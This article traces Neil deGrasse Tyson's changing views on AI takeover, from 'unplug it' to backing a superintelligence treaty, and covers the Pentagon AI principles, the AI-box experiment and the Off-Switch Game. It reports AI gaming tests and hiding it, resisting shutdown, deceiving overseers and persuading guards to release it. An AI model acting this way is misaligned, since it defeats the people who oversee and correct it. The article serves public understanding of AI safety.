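# Neil deGrasse Tyson on AI takeover: from "unplug it" to a treaty against superintelligence

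## Who Tyson is, and the argument he was answering

Neil deGrasse Tyson is an American astrophysicist and science broadcaster. He directs the Hayden Planetarium at the American Museum of Natural History in New York and hosts the podcast StarTalk. For years he told large audiences not to fear an AI takeover, in which AI systems would control what happens instead of people, against people's wishes. On 17 March 2026 he closed a public debate by agreeing with one of his panelists, Nate Soares, that a treaty should forbid the most capable kind of AI. Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian organisation concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, and co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

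Tyson moderates the debate, which the American Museum of Natural History holds every year in memory of the science-fiction writer Isaac Asimov. He had already led a panel on AI in the *2018 Isaac Asimov Memorial Debate* (2018). The *2026 Isaac Asimov Memorial Debate* (2026) had six guests: Soares; Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google; Cynthia Rush, a statistician at Columbia University; Chris Callison-Burch, a computer scientist at the University of Pennsylvania; and Kate Crawford and Latanya Sweeney, who study how AI and other technologies affect society. Tyson told the audience at the start that he was part of a class action against the AI company Anthropic over pirated copies of about nine of his books.

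Tyson is not an AI researcher, and on stage he invited the panel to correct him when he gave his view of what AI can create. He did gain some experience of AI policy at the Pentagon, though.

### The Pentagon's AI principles

The Defense Innovation Board, which Schmidt chaired, was a committee of outside advisers that Secretary of Defense Ash Carter set up in 2016 to bring ideas from business and science into the Pentagon. Carter added Tyson that July, along with Amazon's Jeff Bezos and others, and Tyson was still a voting member in September 2020, according to the board's *Open Meeting Minutes* (2020).

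Pentagon leaders asked the board in July 2018 to propose ethical principles for military AI, as the Department of Defense's *Defense Innovation Board Recommends AI Ethical Guidelines* (2019) records. The board spent 15 months on the task, consulted more than 100 experts and tried out its draft in a tabletop exercise. The Defense Innovation Board's *AI Principles* set five goals, for combat and non-combat systems alike:

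- Responsible: people exercise "appropriate levels of judgment" and remain answerable for how the Pentagon develops and uses AI, and for the outcomes.
- Equitable: the Pentagon takes deliberate steps to avoid unintended bias that would harm people.
- Traceable: technical experts understand how the systems work, and can audit the methods and data behind them.
- Reliable: each system has a well-defined domain of use, and the Pentagon tests its safety and security within that domain for as long as the system exists.
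- Governable: a system can detect and avoid unintended harm, and a person or an automatic mechanism can shut it down if it misbehaves.

The demand that systems be governable comes closest to the question of takeover, and the members argued about it before the vote on 31 October 2019. Their discussion "swirled around the 'off switch question'", according to the Defense Innovation Board's *Open Meeting Minutes* (2019). Tyson attended by phone, and the minutes do not list him among the main speakers. The draft required the Pentagon's systems to be able to disengage or deactivate deployed systems that misbehaved. Some members thought this left too much to chance, according to the Arms Control Association's *Pentagon Board Issues AI Guidelines*, and the board added the words "human or automated" before passing the principles with all in favor. The board thus treated shutdown as something engineers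 have to design into a machine, whereas Tyson's early off-switch argument, that a dangerous AI is no great threat because people can cut its power, takes that ability for granted.

The Pentagon adopted the five principles in February 2020. The Department of Defense's *DOD Adopts Ethical Principles for Artificial Intelligence* keeps the shutdown requirement but drops the words "human or automated" that the members had added.

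At the 2026 debate, Tyson called the principles a code of ethics and said he was "quite proud" of them. He recalled that the board had acted because AI made mistakes and nobody should die from one. But people make mistakes too, so he asked Schmidt when AI would be good enough to make the decision instead of a person, and whether the real reason for keeping a human involved was to have someone to blame. Schmidt answered that AI was not reliable enough for lethal decisions and would not be for a very long time. As he remembered the board's terms, any automation of lethal force needed prior testing, limits in time and space, and a human overseer who knew in advance what would happen.

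That is stricter than the board's wording of the five principles, which sets no time limit and, by asking for "appropriate levels of judgment", leaves open how closely a person must supervise any single strike. Schmidt may have had the board's longer supporting report in mind. Tyson also overstated the work's age, placing it at least a decade back although the vote was less than six and a half years old. Schmidt did not think the board would now decide differently about lethal force, though he added that AI was already far better than people at recognition and planning.

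Neither man mentioned the change in Pentagon policy that winter. In a memo of 9 January, the Department of War (2026), as the administration now calls the Department of Defense, ordered officials to write "any lawful use" into contracts for AI services and to accept that moving too slowly was a greater risk than "imperfect alignment". The memo does not mention or revoke the 2020 principles, but it requires the department to bring all existing AI guidance into line with the memo's directives. By February, the Pentagon had also merged the Defense Innovation Board into a new body, according to Defense One's *New Pentagon science-and-innovation board arrives as administration cuts research funding* (2026).

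### Narrow AI, AGI and superintelligence

Tyson and Schmidt were discussing AI that does a set job and sometimes gets it wrong. The fear of a takeover is about much more capable systems, and the terms for levels of capability are important below.

Narrow AI is built for one or a few tasks, such as finding a route or playing the board game Go. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that can do most intellectual tasks about as well as a person. Superintelligence is AI that is, in Soares's words at the debate, "better than the best humans at every mental task". He said that it did not exist yet but that AI companies were racing to build it. He also said they hoped to run a million copies of such a mind in a data center, at far more than human speed. The language models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT are already no longer narrow AI. Callison-Burch pointed out that they discuss images,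 conduct research as agents and serve as competent research assistants.

Speakers do not keep to these definitions. Schmidt defined superintelligence as intelligence greater than the sum of what humans can do. This is a stricter definition than Soares's, since a machine could outperform every expert in the expert's own field and still fall short of all humans combined. The presenter of a World Economic Forum podcast described AGI as "smarter than humans at just about everything", which is close to what others mean by superintelligence. In March 2026, Tyson named AGI as the frontier that might be dangerous and a moment later spoke of AI that "transcends all of our intelligence". A remark of his about "AI" can therefore be true of navigation apps without applying to superintelligence.

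### The takeover argument

The argument runs in four steps:

1. Companies build a system far more capable than people, including at making plans and inventing technology.
2. The system pursues a goal that its makers did not intend.
3. Most goals are easier to reach with more resources and without interruption, so the system gathers resources and avoids being stopped, whatever its goal happens to be.
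4. People come to harm as a side effect, because the system puts to its own use things that they need, or because they stand in its way.

When Tyson asked Rush how "evil AI" could come out of mathematics, Soares replied that evil had nothing to do with it: "The answer is indifference." He said that computers run much faster than brains, and that machines with the wrong drives would transform the world as humans once did, "and the issue is that we die as a side effect".

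Soares supported the claim about capability by arguing that AI could become dangerous without anyone handing it weapons, since nobody handed weapons to humanity. If 10,000 people were put naked on the savanna, he said, their descendants would work their way up to nuclear arms. He thinks it is dangerous to automate that ability. Tyson doubted, as many people do, that a machine could go beyond the human work it learns from. One panelist, almost certainly Soares, answered him with the example of Tycho Brahe, the sixteenth-century astronomer who recorded the position of Mars night after night. An AI that learns to predict the next entry in Brahe's journal cannot look at the sky, so to predict well it has to find the laws of planetary motion, which Johannes Kepler discovered and Brahe never did. The example refutes the idea that a system trained on human writing can only copy, though it does not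 prove that any given model will make such a discovery. The same speaker said that a recent ChatGPT model had already made new contributions to physics.

There is evidence of unintended goals in systems already in use. When asked for a program that passes certain tests, Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, sometimes edits the tests to make them easier. When told that the user didn't want this, it agrees, but may then do it again and hide it better. The explanation offered on stage was that developers train these systems to pass tests, and that such training can produce a drive to pass them by any means. Soares described the process as growing an AI rather than programming one. Schmidt thought the fix was simple, because the system will do all the steps if instructed to. Soares replied, "Sometimes." The example shows a gap between what people ask for and what training produces. The takeover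 argument also needs something like a lasting goal that a system carries from one task to the next, which this example does not show by itself.

At the debate, Soares did not spell out the step about resources and interruption, which researchers call instrumental convergence. A system with the harmless goal of proving theorems can prove more of them with more computers, and none once somebody switches it off. Steve Omohundro, a computer scientist who did much to develop this idea, has been Tyson's guest in StarTalk's *The Ethics of AI with Batya Friedman & Steve Omohundro*. The off-switch argument is a reply to instrumental convergence, and it works only if people notice the danger in time and can still reach the switch.

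Rush and Schmidt objected to an earlier step in the argument. Rush said that a language model is a mathematical equation with no mind, and that more data would not give it goals of its own unless engineers also added other components around the model. Someone, again almost certainly Soares, replied to her first point that a house cat is only biochemistry and cannot kill you, "but that doesn't mean that tigers are fake". Her second point is more about how AI would get goals than whether it will. Companies have strong reasons to build the extra components, and the research agents that Callison-Burch described are systems of this kind.

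Schmidt objected that the argument depends on discoveries nobody has made, and that people, not the system, set its objective. The second objection doesn't address the worry that training will produce something other than the objective people wrote down. He also expected that people could contain a superintelligence by using other AI systems to control it. Yet he drew a red line at the point where AI begins to improve itself, and said that humanity would then have to decide what to allow. He and Soares were closer than their tone suggested, since both thought that people must step in at some point. Schmidt trusted companies and governments to recognise that point and act, while Soares thought that they were rushing past it without knowing what goes on inside the machines.

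### How to read the record

Tyson has spoken about AI in several roles, and his remarks are better evidence of his views in some than in others. He gives his own opinion as a guest on someone else's programme, but as a moderator he provokes and jokes. When Callison-Burch spoke of coming breakthroughs in medicine, Tyson called them "the silver lining of our extinction", then caught himself: "I should be more neutral, shouldn't I? I'm just the host here." Later, when Callison-Burch said that job losses were a far more serious problem than a killer robot, Tyson replied "No, it's not", and immediately added that he was kidding. Lines like these are poor evidence of what he believes, but his closing speech that evening is much better evidence, because in it he gave his own conclusion.

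Tyson hosts StarTalk, and his guests disagree with one another. In February 2026 he interviewed Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, who said that AI could surpass human reasoning and can deceive, according to The Singju Post (2026). StarTalk's *AGI, Immortality, & Visions of the Future with Adam Becker* featured a science writer who is sceptical of the technology industry's predictions. Hosting these conversations doesn't mean that Tyson shares the views of his guests or of his co-hosts, Chuck Nice and Gary O'Reilly.

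Some of Tyson's statements are available only in a reporter's words. InformationWeek's *DOS Won't Hunt*, an account of a conference speech, says in the reporter's own words that Tyson dismissed the idea of "mechanized AI overlords". In the milder direct quotation beside it, he complains that people presume the captains of industry who voice fear of AI know what they are talking about. Even direct quotations vary slightly. The museum's transcript of his 2026 closing speech has "No one should build it", while TechRadar's *That branch of AI is lethal* has "Nobody should build it".

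The museum's transcript has its own errors, including some about who was speaking. It assigns to Schmidt a question that begins "Eric, is AI its own Wild West?", which must be Tyson's. It also assigns Schmidt the passage about Claude editing its tests, although Soares soon returns to that example as his own and Schmidt then argues against it. It attributes the house cat passage and the opening of the Brahe story to Callison-Burch, and most of the Brahe story to Tyson, who therefore seems to refute the doubt about AI's originality that he had raised a minute before. Context suggests that Soares was speaking in the Claude, house cat and Brahe passages, but anyone quoting them should first check the museum's video.

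## The early dismissals: a dangerous machine could be unplugged

By April 2015, HuffPost had published a round-up of famous people's views on the dangers of AI, including those of Elon Musk, Stephen Hawking and Bill Gates. Most were worried, but Tyson was not. He argued then that machines would have no reason to take over if nobody programmed emotions into them. SelfAwarePatterns' *Should we fear AI?*, a blog post about the round-up, called this the only answer worth listening to and added an explanation. It argued that evolution gave animals emotions, which make them want things, while a machine has only the motives its makers give it, so a machine without emotions would not want to take over the world.

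The weak point is that a goal can drive a machine's behavior just as an emotion can. A commenter under the post gave two examples from programs that evolve designs by trial and error. One had to produce a circuit whose output was a sine wave, a smooth and regular oscillation. It produced a set of wires that acted as an antenna and picked up a sine wave from a nearby source. Another had to design a jointed robot body that would cover as much ground as possible in a fixed time, and it produced a tower that fell over. Neither program felt anything, and both did exactly what people had asked. The blogger replied that nobody had put such programs in charge of the power grid. That is a fair point about caution, but it doesn't address emotions.

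### Who said "unplug it"

The plug came up that same spring, and Tyson was not the one who reached for it. He had interviewed Musk for StarTalk's *The Future of Humanity with Elon Musk*, broadcast on 22 March 2015, and discussed the interview in the studio with Chuck Nice and the science broadcaster Bill Nye. Musk had told him that superintelligence was more dangerous than nuclear weapons, according to a post by StarTalk (2015) the day before. (Tyson drew the nuclear comparison himself when he called for a treaty in 2026, as TechRadar reported.)

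Motherboard's *Elon Musk on Superintelligent Robots* quotes the studio conversation. Nye said that a fifth of the world's people had no electricity and that behind every reliable computer somebody is "shoveling the coal". He asked, "What happens if you unplug the supercomputer or intelligence?" Tyson answered that people like Musk fear the machine would stop you. Nye wondered how a computer could create something to do that, and thought the problem looked solvable.

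In March 2015, Nye argued that a dangerous machine could be switched off. Tyson gave the standard objection, but he was passing on other people's fear. StarTalk's post said that nobody in the studio shared Musk's worries, and SelfAwarePatterns' *Neil deGrasse Tyson interviews Elon Musk* (2015) found neither Tyson nor Nye particularly concerned. Nye said much the same about unplugging to Big Think in 2016, which makes it easy to credit Nye's words to Tyson.

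Tyson used the line too, according to the neuroscientist and writer Sam Harris. In a conversation transcribed in MIRI's *Sam Harris and Eliezer Yudkowsky on "AI: Racing Toward the Brink"* (2018), Harris recalled Tyson saying on Harris's podcast that if an AI misbehaved, "I'll just unplug it, or I'll take out a shotgun and shoot it". Harris was paraphrasing, and introduced the words with "He says things like". The remark likely comes from the episode "Thinking in Public", and Nautilus' *Why Neil deGrasse Tyson Shuns Sam Harris' Swamp of Controversy* records that Tyson was the guest.

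The best evidence that Tyson dismissed the danger of AI is his own account. In February 2018 he told an audience that he had publicly declared himself "fearless of A.I." because he could "just unplug it" or, "since this is America", shoot it. His account makes the attribution secure, but the original wording and date remain uncertain. He also advised Stephen Colbert not to fear AI, but the clip circulates without a reliable date, so it doesn't help establish when he held each view.

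### The 2018 Asimov debate

Tyson made that confession at the end of the Asimov debate on 13 February 2018, after giving little sign of it for most of the evening. His panel included two academics, Michael Wellman, a computer scientist at the University of Michigan, and Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute. The other three panelists came from industry: John Giannandrea, who led search and AI at Google; Ruchir Puri, chief architect of IBM's Watson; and Helen Greiner, co-founder of iRobot, which makes the Roomba vacuum cleaner.

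The industry guests were calmer. Greiner said that robots would be safe because a dangerous one would end up on the scrapheap, back at the shop or in a lawsuit. If a Roomba "gets uppity", she added, "you just give it a whack". This is the off-switch argument, and it is sound for a vacuum cleaner. Giannandrea thought AGI was years or decades away, and noted that Google's Go program could not play noughts and crosses. Puri said that a computer needed some 750 pictures to learn what a cat was, while his small daughters had needed one. These arguments were reasonable in 2018, but they are much less convincing now that a single language model can play simple games, write programs and recognise a cat.

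Tyson argued the opposite, saying that the calculator on his hip calculated better than any human who ever lived and that the list of such superhuman tools kept growing. He asked whether AGI wouldn't also be superhuman from the day it arrived. Giannandrea objected that a collection of narrow tools does not turn into AGI. Tyson replied that he was asking only what AGI would be like once it existed. Tegmark and Wellman agreed that it would probably go well beyond people. Tegmark said that the width of the birth canal limits the size of the human brain, and that there is nothing special about the resulting level of intelligence. Giannandrea answered that AGI should be compared with billions of people who talk and cooperate. Wellman replied that speech is a very narrow channel compared with those computers can use to communicate with one another.

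Tyson then said his "deepest skepticism" was about whether AI would turn out as people imagine it, especially in films. He argued that nobody understands human consciousness, so nobody can declare that a clever enough computer will acquire it. As evidence, he said bookshops have shelves of books on consciousness but only about two on gravity, because people stop writing books about what they understand.

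The premise is sound, but little about danger follows from it. Wellman said that he did not understand consciousness either, and that it might not matter, because a machine that can do every job as well as any person presents the same problem whether or not it is conscious. Tegmark agreed that consciousness need not affect how a machine treats people, though it perhaps should affect how people treat the machine. Someone in the audience later asked whether an AI that developed emotions might come to dislike humans. Tegmark replied that a machine can be dangerous with no emotions at all, adding "you wouldn't want to be chased by a heat-seeking missile, would you?" His reply also addressed, in effect, Tyson's 2015 position.

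Wellman's own example was a driverless car that hits a cyclist because swerving would have woken its passenger. The car does what its instructions imply, which is not what anyone wanted. Wellman did not think that robots would suddenly decide to get rid of humans, and he thought the danger from present-day robots lay with whoever programs and controls them. He was less sure about superintelligence. He said it might come sooner or later than people expected, and that much had to be worked out well before then.

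Another audience member asked whether pulling the plug on a sentient machine that was trying to kill you would be murder. Tegmark answered the ethical question, but nobody on the panel asked whether you would be able to pull the plug.

### "It gets out of the box every time"

Tyson took that up after the last question, when he told the audience about "an A.I. epiphany I had two days ago". He had been confident that he could unplug or shoot an unruly AI. Then he listened to a podcast on which Harris mentioned Tyson's remark about this to an AI expert, whose name Tyson had forgotten. The two discussed whether people could keep a powerful AI safely in a box, cut off from the internet and the economy. As Tyson remembered it, the guest said, "It gets out of the box every time."

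Tyson asked himself how a confined AI could get out, and was convinced by the answer that "it's smarter than you". He reasoned that it would understand what he felt and wanted, and could find an argument to persuade him to let it out. He compared people to chimpanzees who have agreed to stay out of a room because they suspect a trap. A human tosses in a banana, which the chimpanzees hadn't foreseen, and catches them when they go in after it. Tyson ended with a joke, as he often does: "Yes, we're all going to die. No."

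The expert was Eliezer Yudkowsky, Soares's colleague at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Yudkowsky and Soares, who co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, are the two men who moved Tyson furthest on AI, eight years apart. MIRI's published transcript closely matches Tyson's account. In it, Harris brings up the unplugging remark, returns to it after Yudkowsky has dealt with another objection, and introduces the box as the way to answer it. Tyson heard the argument through Harris, and Yudkowsky's explanation of the box changed his mind.

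This puts the change at about 11 February 2018, so Tyson had given up his simplest reason for not fearing AI nearly five years before the release of ChatGPT. A clip titled "Neil deGrasse Tyson changes his mind about A.I." most probably shows this speech.

Tyson gave up only that reason, however. He conceded in the speech that a person could not count on keeping a much more intelligent system confined, but he left open whether anyone will build such a system, how soon, and whether governments should prevent it. The objection was not entirely new to him. He had put a version of it to Nye in 2015, but he lacked an answer when Nye asked how a computer could stop you from pulling the plug. Yudkowsky's answer was that the computer need not build anything, because it can talk to the person who would unplug it.

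### What the AI-box experiment can prove

Responding to Tyson, Yudkowsky told Harris that Tyson had not asked himself what he would do if he were in the box and someone less intelligent were pointing a gun at him. Yudkowsky said Tyson would work out what the person outside wanted to hear, rather than demand money and an internet connection and wait to be shot.

Yudkowsky devised the AI-box experiment to persuade sceptics of this. Somebody on a mailing list had said that he could always turn an AI off, or refuse to let it out. Yudkowsky proposed a role-play by text chat in which he would play the AI and the sceptic would play a gatekeeper. If the gatekeeper had not released him after a couple of hours, Yudkowsky would pay him $10. The gatekeeper let him out. The man who ran the list still believed that nothing a superintelligence said could persuade him to release it. He played for $20 and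 also let Yudkowsky out.

The players agreed never to reveal what they had said. Yudkowsky told Harris that he had no secret trick and had done it "the hard way". The secrecy was part of the point, since people facing a superintelligence would not know in advance what it might try either. Yudkowsky calls this cognitive uncontainability. Someone from the Middle Ages who saw the design of an air conditioner would not recognise it as a way to cool a room, because it relies on physical laws unknown at the time. He argues that the human mind also runs on laws that nobody yet knows, and that a superintelligence could exploit them. Tyson's banana is a simpler version, in which the chimpanzees understand the object but do not expect it.

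Tyson's "every time" is wrong as a report of the experiment. Yudkowsky told Harris only about his first two games, both of which he won. In his 2008 essay *Shut Up and Do the Impossible!*, he wrote that he played three more for higher stakes, winning the first and losing the next two before he stopped, which left him with three wins and two losses. The phrase is better taken as a prediction about superintelligence, which five games between humans can't establish.

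They do at least refute the gatekeepers' claim that no words could make them open the box, since a single release is enough to do that. But the players were few and chose to take part, the early stakes were trivial, and without the transcripts nobody else can judge whether the same methods would work on a trained guard watching a real AI. Still, a real box would have to hold through many conversations, so a guard who usually says no would not be enough. If an AI had a one-in-ten chance of talking its way out in any single conversation, the chance that it would still be inside after 20 independent conversations would be 0.9^20, or about 12%.

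### Whether people could reach the switch

A box keeps an AI from acting on the world, while an off switch stops one that is already acting. Tyson did not distinguish between the two safeguards. His shotgun is a kind of off switch, and the case for it is stronger than his joke suggests.

As Nye's coal example suggests, every AI runs on physical machines that need electricity, cooling and repair, all of which people supply. The largest systems need big data centers, which are hard to hide. Cutting the power also doesn't require understanding what has gone wrong inside the system, which is a great advantage when even its makers can't explain its behavior. Engineers can install several independent switches and practice using them. The blogger at SelfAwarePatterns added that people are wary of letting automated systems make important decisions unsupervised. He expected people to ask a superintelligent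 AI for its plan before letting it act, and to keep the option of telling it to stop. These precautions are good practice for today's industrial robots or a failing navigation app.

The difficulty begins when the system can foresee being switched off. Instrumental convergence then gives it a reason to keep people from using the switch, as Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008). Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, illustrated this with a robot sent for coffee, in a line Yudkowsky quoted to Harris: "You can't bring the coffee if you're dead." The robot would have this reason even if it had no fear of death or wish to live.

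If such a system openly resisted being switched off, it would give people a reason to do it. Yudkowsky expects deception instead, because many goals are easier to reach if people believe you are friendly. A con man may deceive people for money without enjoying it. A commenter at SelfAwarePatterns had raised the same worry in 2015, warning that an AI asked for its plan first could bury the important consequence in detail, leave it out of the summary, or wait until people had stopped checking. Such deception requires a lasting goal and some understanding of the system's own situation, and the circuit and the falling tower show neither. But a system that had both would try to hide the danger that people must notice before they use the switch.

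Software can also be copied. Unplugging one computer does not stop a copy running on another, possibly in a country whose government does not want to help. Harris's conversation began from the assumption that developers would at least keep a dangerous system off the internet, but he doubted they would. Yudkowsky worried that developers would see going without an internet connection as too great a competitive handicap. Companies now routinely connect their models to the internet.

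People may also be reluctant to unplug an AI they depend on. Tyson described this kind of dependence well in 2018, but he didn't connect it to unplugging a machine. He told the audience that nobody panics any more when an airport tram has no driver, and that airliners that once had four people in the cockpit now barely need one. He called the change "real and irreversible". If hospitals, banks and power companies come to rely on an AI in the same way, people will still be able to switch it off, but doing so will itself cause harm. Officials would have to be sure of the danger before they accepted that harm, and a system good at appearing safe would keep them in doubt.

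Since then, some AI models have interfered with attempts to shut them down in tests, and others have got out of environments that their developers believed were closed.

### A machine that would let you switch it off

Russell and his colleagues also looked for a way to make the off switch work. *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), by Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Russell and two co-authors, concludes that a machine would have an incentive to leave people in control of its switch if it was trying to do what a person wants and was unsure what that was.

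Suppose a robot is considering an action that it estimates has a 0.6 probability of helping its owner, with a value of +10, and a 0.4 probability of doing harm, with a value of -10. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait. If it waits, the owner, who knows whether the action is good, either allows it or switches the robot off.

| Robot's choice | If the action would help (0.6) | If the action would harm (0.4) | Expected value |
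|---|---|---|---|
| Act at once | +10 | -10 | 2 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Let the owner decide | +10 | 0 | 6 |

Waiting is worth 6 because the owner allows the good action and stops the bad one. The robot therefore has its own reason to keep the switch working, since it can learn from the owner's decision whether the action is good.

The robot has less reason to wait as it becomes more confident that its action is good. If the probability it assigns to that, *p*, is at least one half, acting at once is worth 20*p* - 10 and waiting is worth 10*p*, so it gains 10(1 - *p*) by waiting. The gain is 4 when *p* is 0.6, 0.1 when *p* is 0.99, and zero when the robot is certain. When the robot is nearly certain, even a slight loss from delay would make acting at once the better choice.

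If the owner also makes mistakes, with probability *e*, waiting is worth 10(*p* - *e*). Waiting is then better than acting only if *e* is less than 1 - *p*, meaning that the owner is less likely to be wrong than the robot is. With the numbers in the table, the robot should defer to an owner who is wrong up to 40% of the time. If it is 99% confident, it should overrule an owner who is wrong more than 1% of the time.

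That would be acceptable if the robot's confidence were always justified. But suppose the robot is certain the action is good when the true probability is still 0.6. It sees no benefit in waiting, so it acts before anyone can use the off switch, even though the switch is within reach. Its owner gets an expected value of 2, when a well-informed decision would have brought 6.

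## After ChatGPT: one more technology that society absorbs

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and by the following spring interviewers were asking Tyson whether AI would take people's jobs or end civilization. His answers no longer relied on the off switch. He argued that computers had been taking on mental work for decades, and that society had absorbed each advance and would absorb this one too. Much of what he said between 2023 and 2025 was about jobs, fakes or art, and only some of it was about takeover.

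### 2023: "no extra reason to freak out"

In an interview with VladTV, apparently in April 2023, Tyson discussed the killer robots in the television series *The Mandalorian*. We Got This Covered's *'So you compartmentalize it'* reports that he thought people could meet a similar fate if they left themselves "susceptible" to AI. He proposed building better firewalls and limiting each system to a few tasks, just as "you don't give the coffee maker control over your car". He thus treated takeover as possible but thought ordinary engineering could prevent it.

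On 4 May he told the Fox News Rundown podcast that the "immediate threat" was fakes, such as copies of a person's voice. In Fox News' *Astrophysicist Neil deGrasse Tyson warns AI could be 'nail in the coffin'*, he wondered whether fakes would get so good that nobody would trust the internet and people would shut it down. That March, the Future of Life Institute had published an open letter asking developers to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Tyson called a pause "completely unrealistic", because countries worldwide cared about AI and a letter would not stop them. He thought the signatories should have called for a greater effort to foresee and prevent the harms.

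His comments to Fox News Digital around the same time, on jobs, education and creativity, are his fullest statement of the absorption view. He accepted that AI would replace jobs, as technology had done since the start of the industrial era, but said it was a mistake to assume that no new ones would follow. More people have jobs than ever, he said, "yet none of them are making buggy whips". When computers overtook people at calculation, scientists "absorbed it" and moved on to harder problems. He admitted a strong urge to declare that "this time is different" now that AI was starting to replace creativity, but resisted it. If AI could compose a better opera than a human, he said, people should let it. He thought that trying to ban AI's progress was futile and that people should develop tools to tame it.

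Tyson spoke more directly about takeover in his opening keynote at Rev 4, a data science conference in New York. Domino Data Lab's *Rev 4 Goes ALL IN as Generative AI Begins Its Meteoric Rise* (2023) recapped the keynote on 2 June. He said that navigation apps already did people's thinking for them and that nobody had predicted the end of the world when a computer won at chess. InformationWeek's *Neil deGrasse Tyson on Calling Out Bad Data and Appreciating AI* quotes him as doubting that AI was "uniquely placed to end civilization relative to other powerful tools". He added: "We should fear it enough to monitor our actions closely." His comparison with other powerful tools is less reassuring than it sounds, since they include nuclear weapons.

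Later that month, in *Star-struck and AI Futures with Neil deGrasse Tyson (Part 1)*, an episode of the podcast Hunger for Wholeness, he told Ilia Delio that there was "no extra reason to freak out now". He said that machines had replaced muscle and were now replacing brain power, which left him free to use his brain for other things or go to the beach. Delio asked whether robots might eventually take over. Tyson replied that humanoid robots were novelties and that AI was heading towards doing particular tasks, as in a self-driving car, which is a robot without hands or feet. But a system doesn't need a human shape to take control. Tyson also allowed that "true AI" would have its own thoughts and said he had no problem with that, but he didn't ask what such a system might want.

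### Matt Ginsberg and the "scariest part"

Tyson sounded less relaxed a month later, in StarTalk's *Will AI Replace Us? with Matt Ginsberg* (2023). Ginsberg was a software engineer at X, the division of Google's parent company that works on long-shot projects. Tyson described AI that teaches itself and achieves something like consciousness, and called AGI "the scariest part of AI" under discussion, though he was partly describing other people's fears.

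Ginsberg agreed that AGI was scary but did not think it was near. He argued that language models have no notion of truth and only predict what an expert would say. He had asked Bard, Google's chatbot at the time, whether the phase of the moon was correlated with the amount of chicken eaten in Denmark. Bard answered that it was and cited a paper that did not exist. Tyson did not dispute Ginsberg's conclusion about AGI, and later suggested renaming the technology "artificial idiocy".

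Tyson challenged Ginsberg on whether AI could discover anything new. Astronomers, he said, can give a computer a catalog of everything they know and have it flag whatever doesn't fit. Ginsberg replied that this works only for kinds of surprise that people have thought to define. Tyson conceded the point after Ginsberg gave an example. If two distant pulsars, stars that emit regular pulses, were perfectly synchronized, the program would just log two ordinary pulsars.

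The paper Bard invented shows that the system was unreliable, but an unreliable system can still be powerful. Ginsberg had written a program that chose plays in American football. He said it could predict a team's exact play only about 20% of the time, yet it easily beat human coaches in his simulations.

The two men also disagreed about fakes, an issue separate from takeover. Tyson saw a positive side to total distrust of the internet, because even believers in the QAnon conspiracy theory would stop trusting what they read. Ginsberg answered that people trying to do good would lose their audience's trust as well. InformationWeek had similarly objected that Tyson, in his Rev 4 keynote, presumed society would ultimately reject misinformation. Tyson has since demonstrated how persuasive a fake can be in a StarTalk video, described in The Daily Dot's *Neil deGrasse Tyson shows how AI can be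 used to mislead*. In it, an AI-generated Tyson announces that the Earth might be flat, and then the real one reveals the trick.

### Friedman and Omohundro: tools without agency

On 13 December 2024 StarTalk released its episode with Batya Friedman and Steve Omohundro. Five days earlier both had received an award from the Future of Life Institute, which also sponsored the episode. The third recipient was the late James Moor, a pioneer of computer ethics, according to the institute's *Laying the foundations for ethics and safety in computing and AI* (2024) and Tyson's tribute. StarTalk's transcripts don't label the speakers, so the attributions to Tyson here and in the Becker episode are inferred from context.

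Friedman, a professor at the University of Washington, argued that engineers should treat human values as design constraints, like cost or weight, and consult everyone a technology will affect. Her laboratory had asked former prisoners, immigrants and others about Washington State's rules for technology in its courts. Some said that if they were refused parole, they wanted to hear it from a person. The state's Supreme Court later approved new principles on human contact.

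Tyson objected that an inventor should be free to explore and that ethics could come afterwards. "Is there an ethical knife?" he asked. Friedman wanted more freedom for discovering how nature works than for building tools for use in society, and Tyson agreed. His knife comparison doesn't address people's worries about takeover, because a knife has no goals and does nothing until somebody picks it up.

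Omohundro, whose argument about shutdown Tyson's audience also heard that day, wanted to limit AI to tools that help people solve problems and have no agency of their own. Tyson readily agreed, saying that astrophysicists had long used AI as a "brilliant, beautiful tool" and did not work with the kind that had agency. This is the closest he came in these years to distinguishing AI that people should keep from AI they should not build.

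Omohundro warned that the limit would be hard to enforce. OpenAI was founded to focus on safety, and some of its researchers left to found Anthropic because they thought OpenAI had lost that focus. In his account, both companies then became more commercial. People had also downloaded open models hundreds of millions of times. He proposed building limits into the chips themselves and using mathematical proof to guarantee that the limits would hold, with AI helping to design the hardware. One of the hosts compared this to asking an AI to design its own prison cell.

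After the guests had gone, Tyson doubted that any nation could decide on its own to do only ethical things with a new technology, since others would not follow. He said that the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to ban nuclear tests around the time computers could calculate what a test would show, "so we didn't really stop testing". He is right that testing continued, but the simpler reason is that the 1963 treaty left underground tests legal. He said of Friedman's optimism, "I wish I was as hopeful as Batya is." His doubts are a serious objection to the treaty he would call for 15 months later.

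### Becker and the harnessed horse

Tyson's remarks to TMZ on 19 November 2025 were only about jobs and creativity. In TMZ's *Neil deGrasse Tyson Says A.I. Ain't Funny Enough to Replace Comics*, he rates AI's jokes at "a bad dad-joke level". He also asks where artists' sympathy was when machines took factory workers' jobs.

Nine days later StarTalk released its episode with Adam Becker, who has a doctorate in cosmology and had written a book about the technology industry's visions of the future. Becker attacked the idea of the singularity, a point at which AI improves itself so quickly that it gains almost godlike powers. He said that intelligence is not a single number that a machine can keep turning up, and that exponential trends always end because they run out of resources. He called a godlike AGI incoherent. He also said that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute gives its staff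 no retirement plans because it thinks the end is near, and the hosts joked about it. Less than four months later, Tyson sided with that institute's president.

Tyson questioned some of this. He said computers had become far more efficient since the days when one filled a room, so demand for energy would not obviously stop their progress. When Becker dismissed the hope that AGI would solve global warming, one of the hosts, probably Tyson, asked why that hope was crazy if AGI was smarter than people. Becker answered that people already know the solution and that their own behavior is the obstacle. Nobody challenged his use of the word "incoherent", although AGI in the ordinary sense, with no godlike powers, is a coherent idea.

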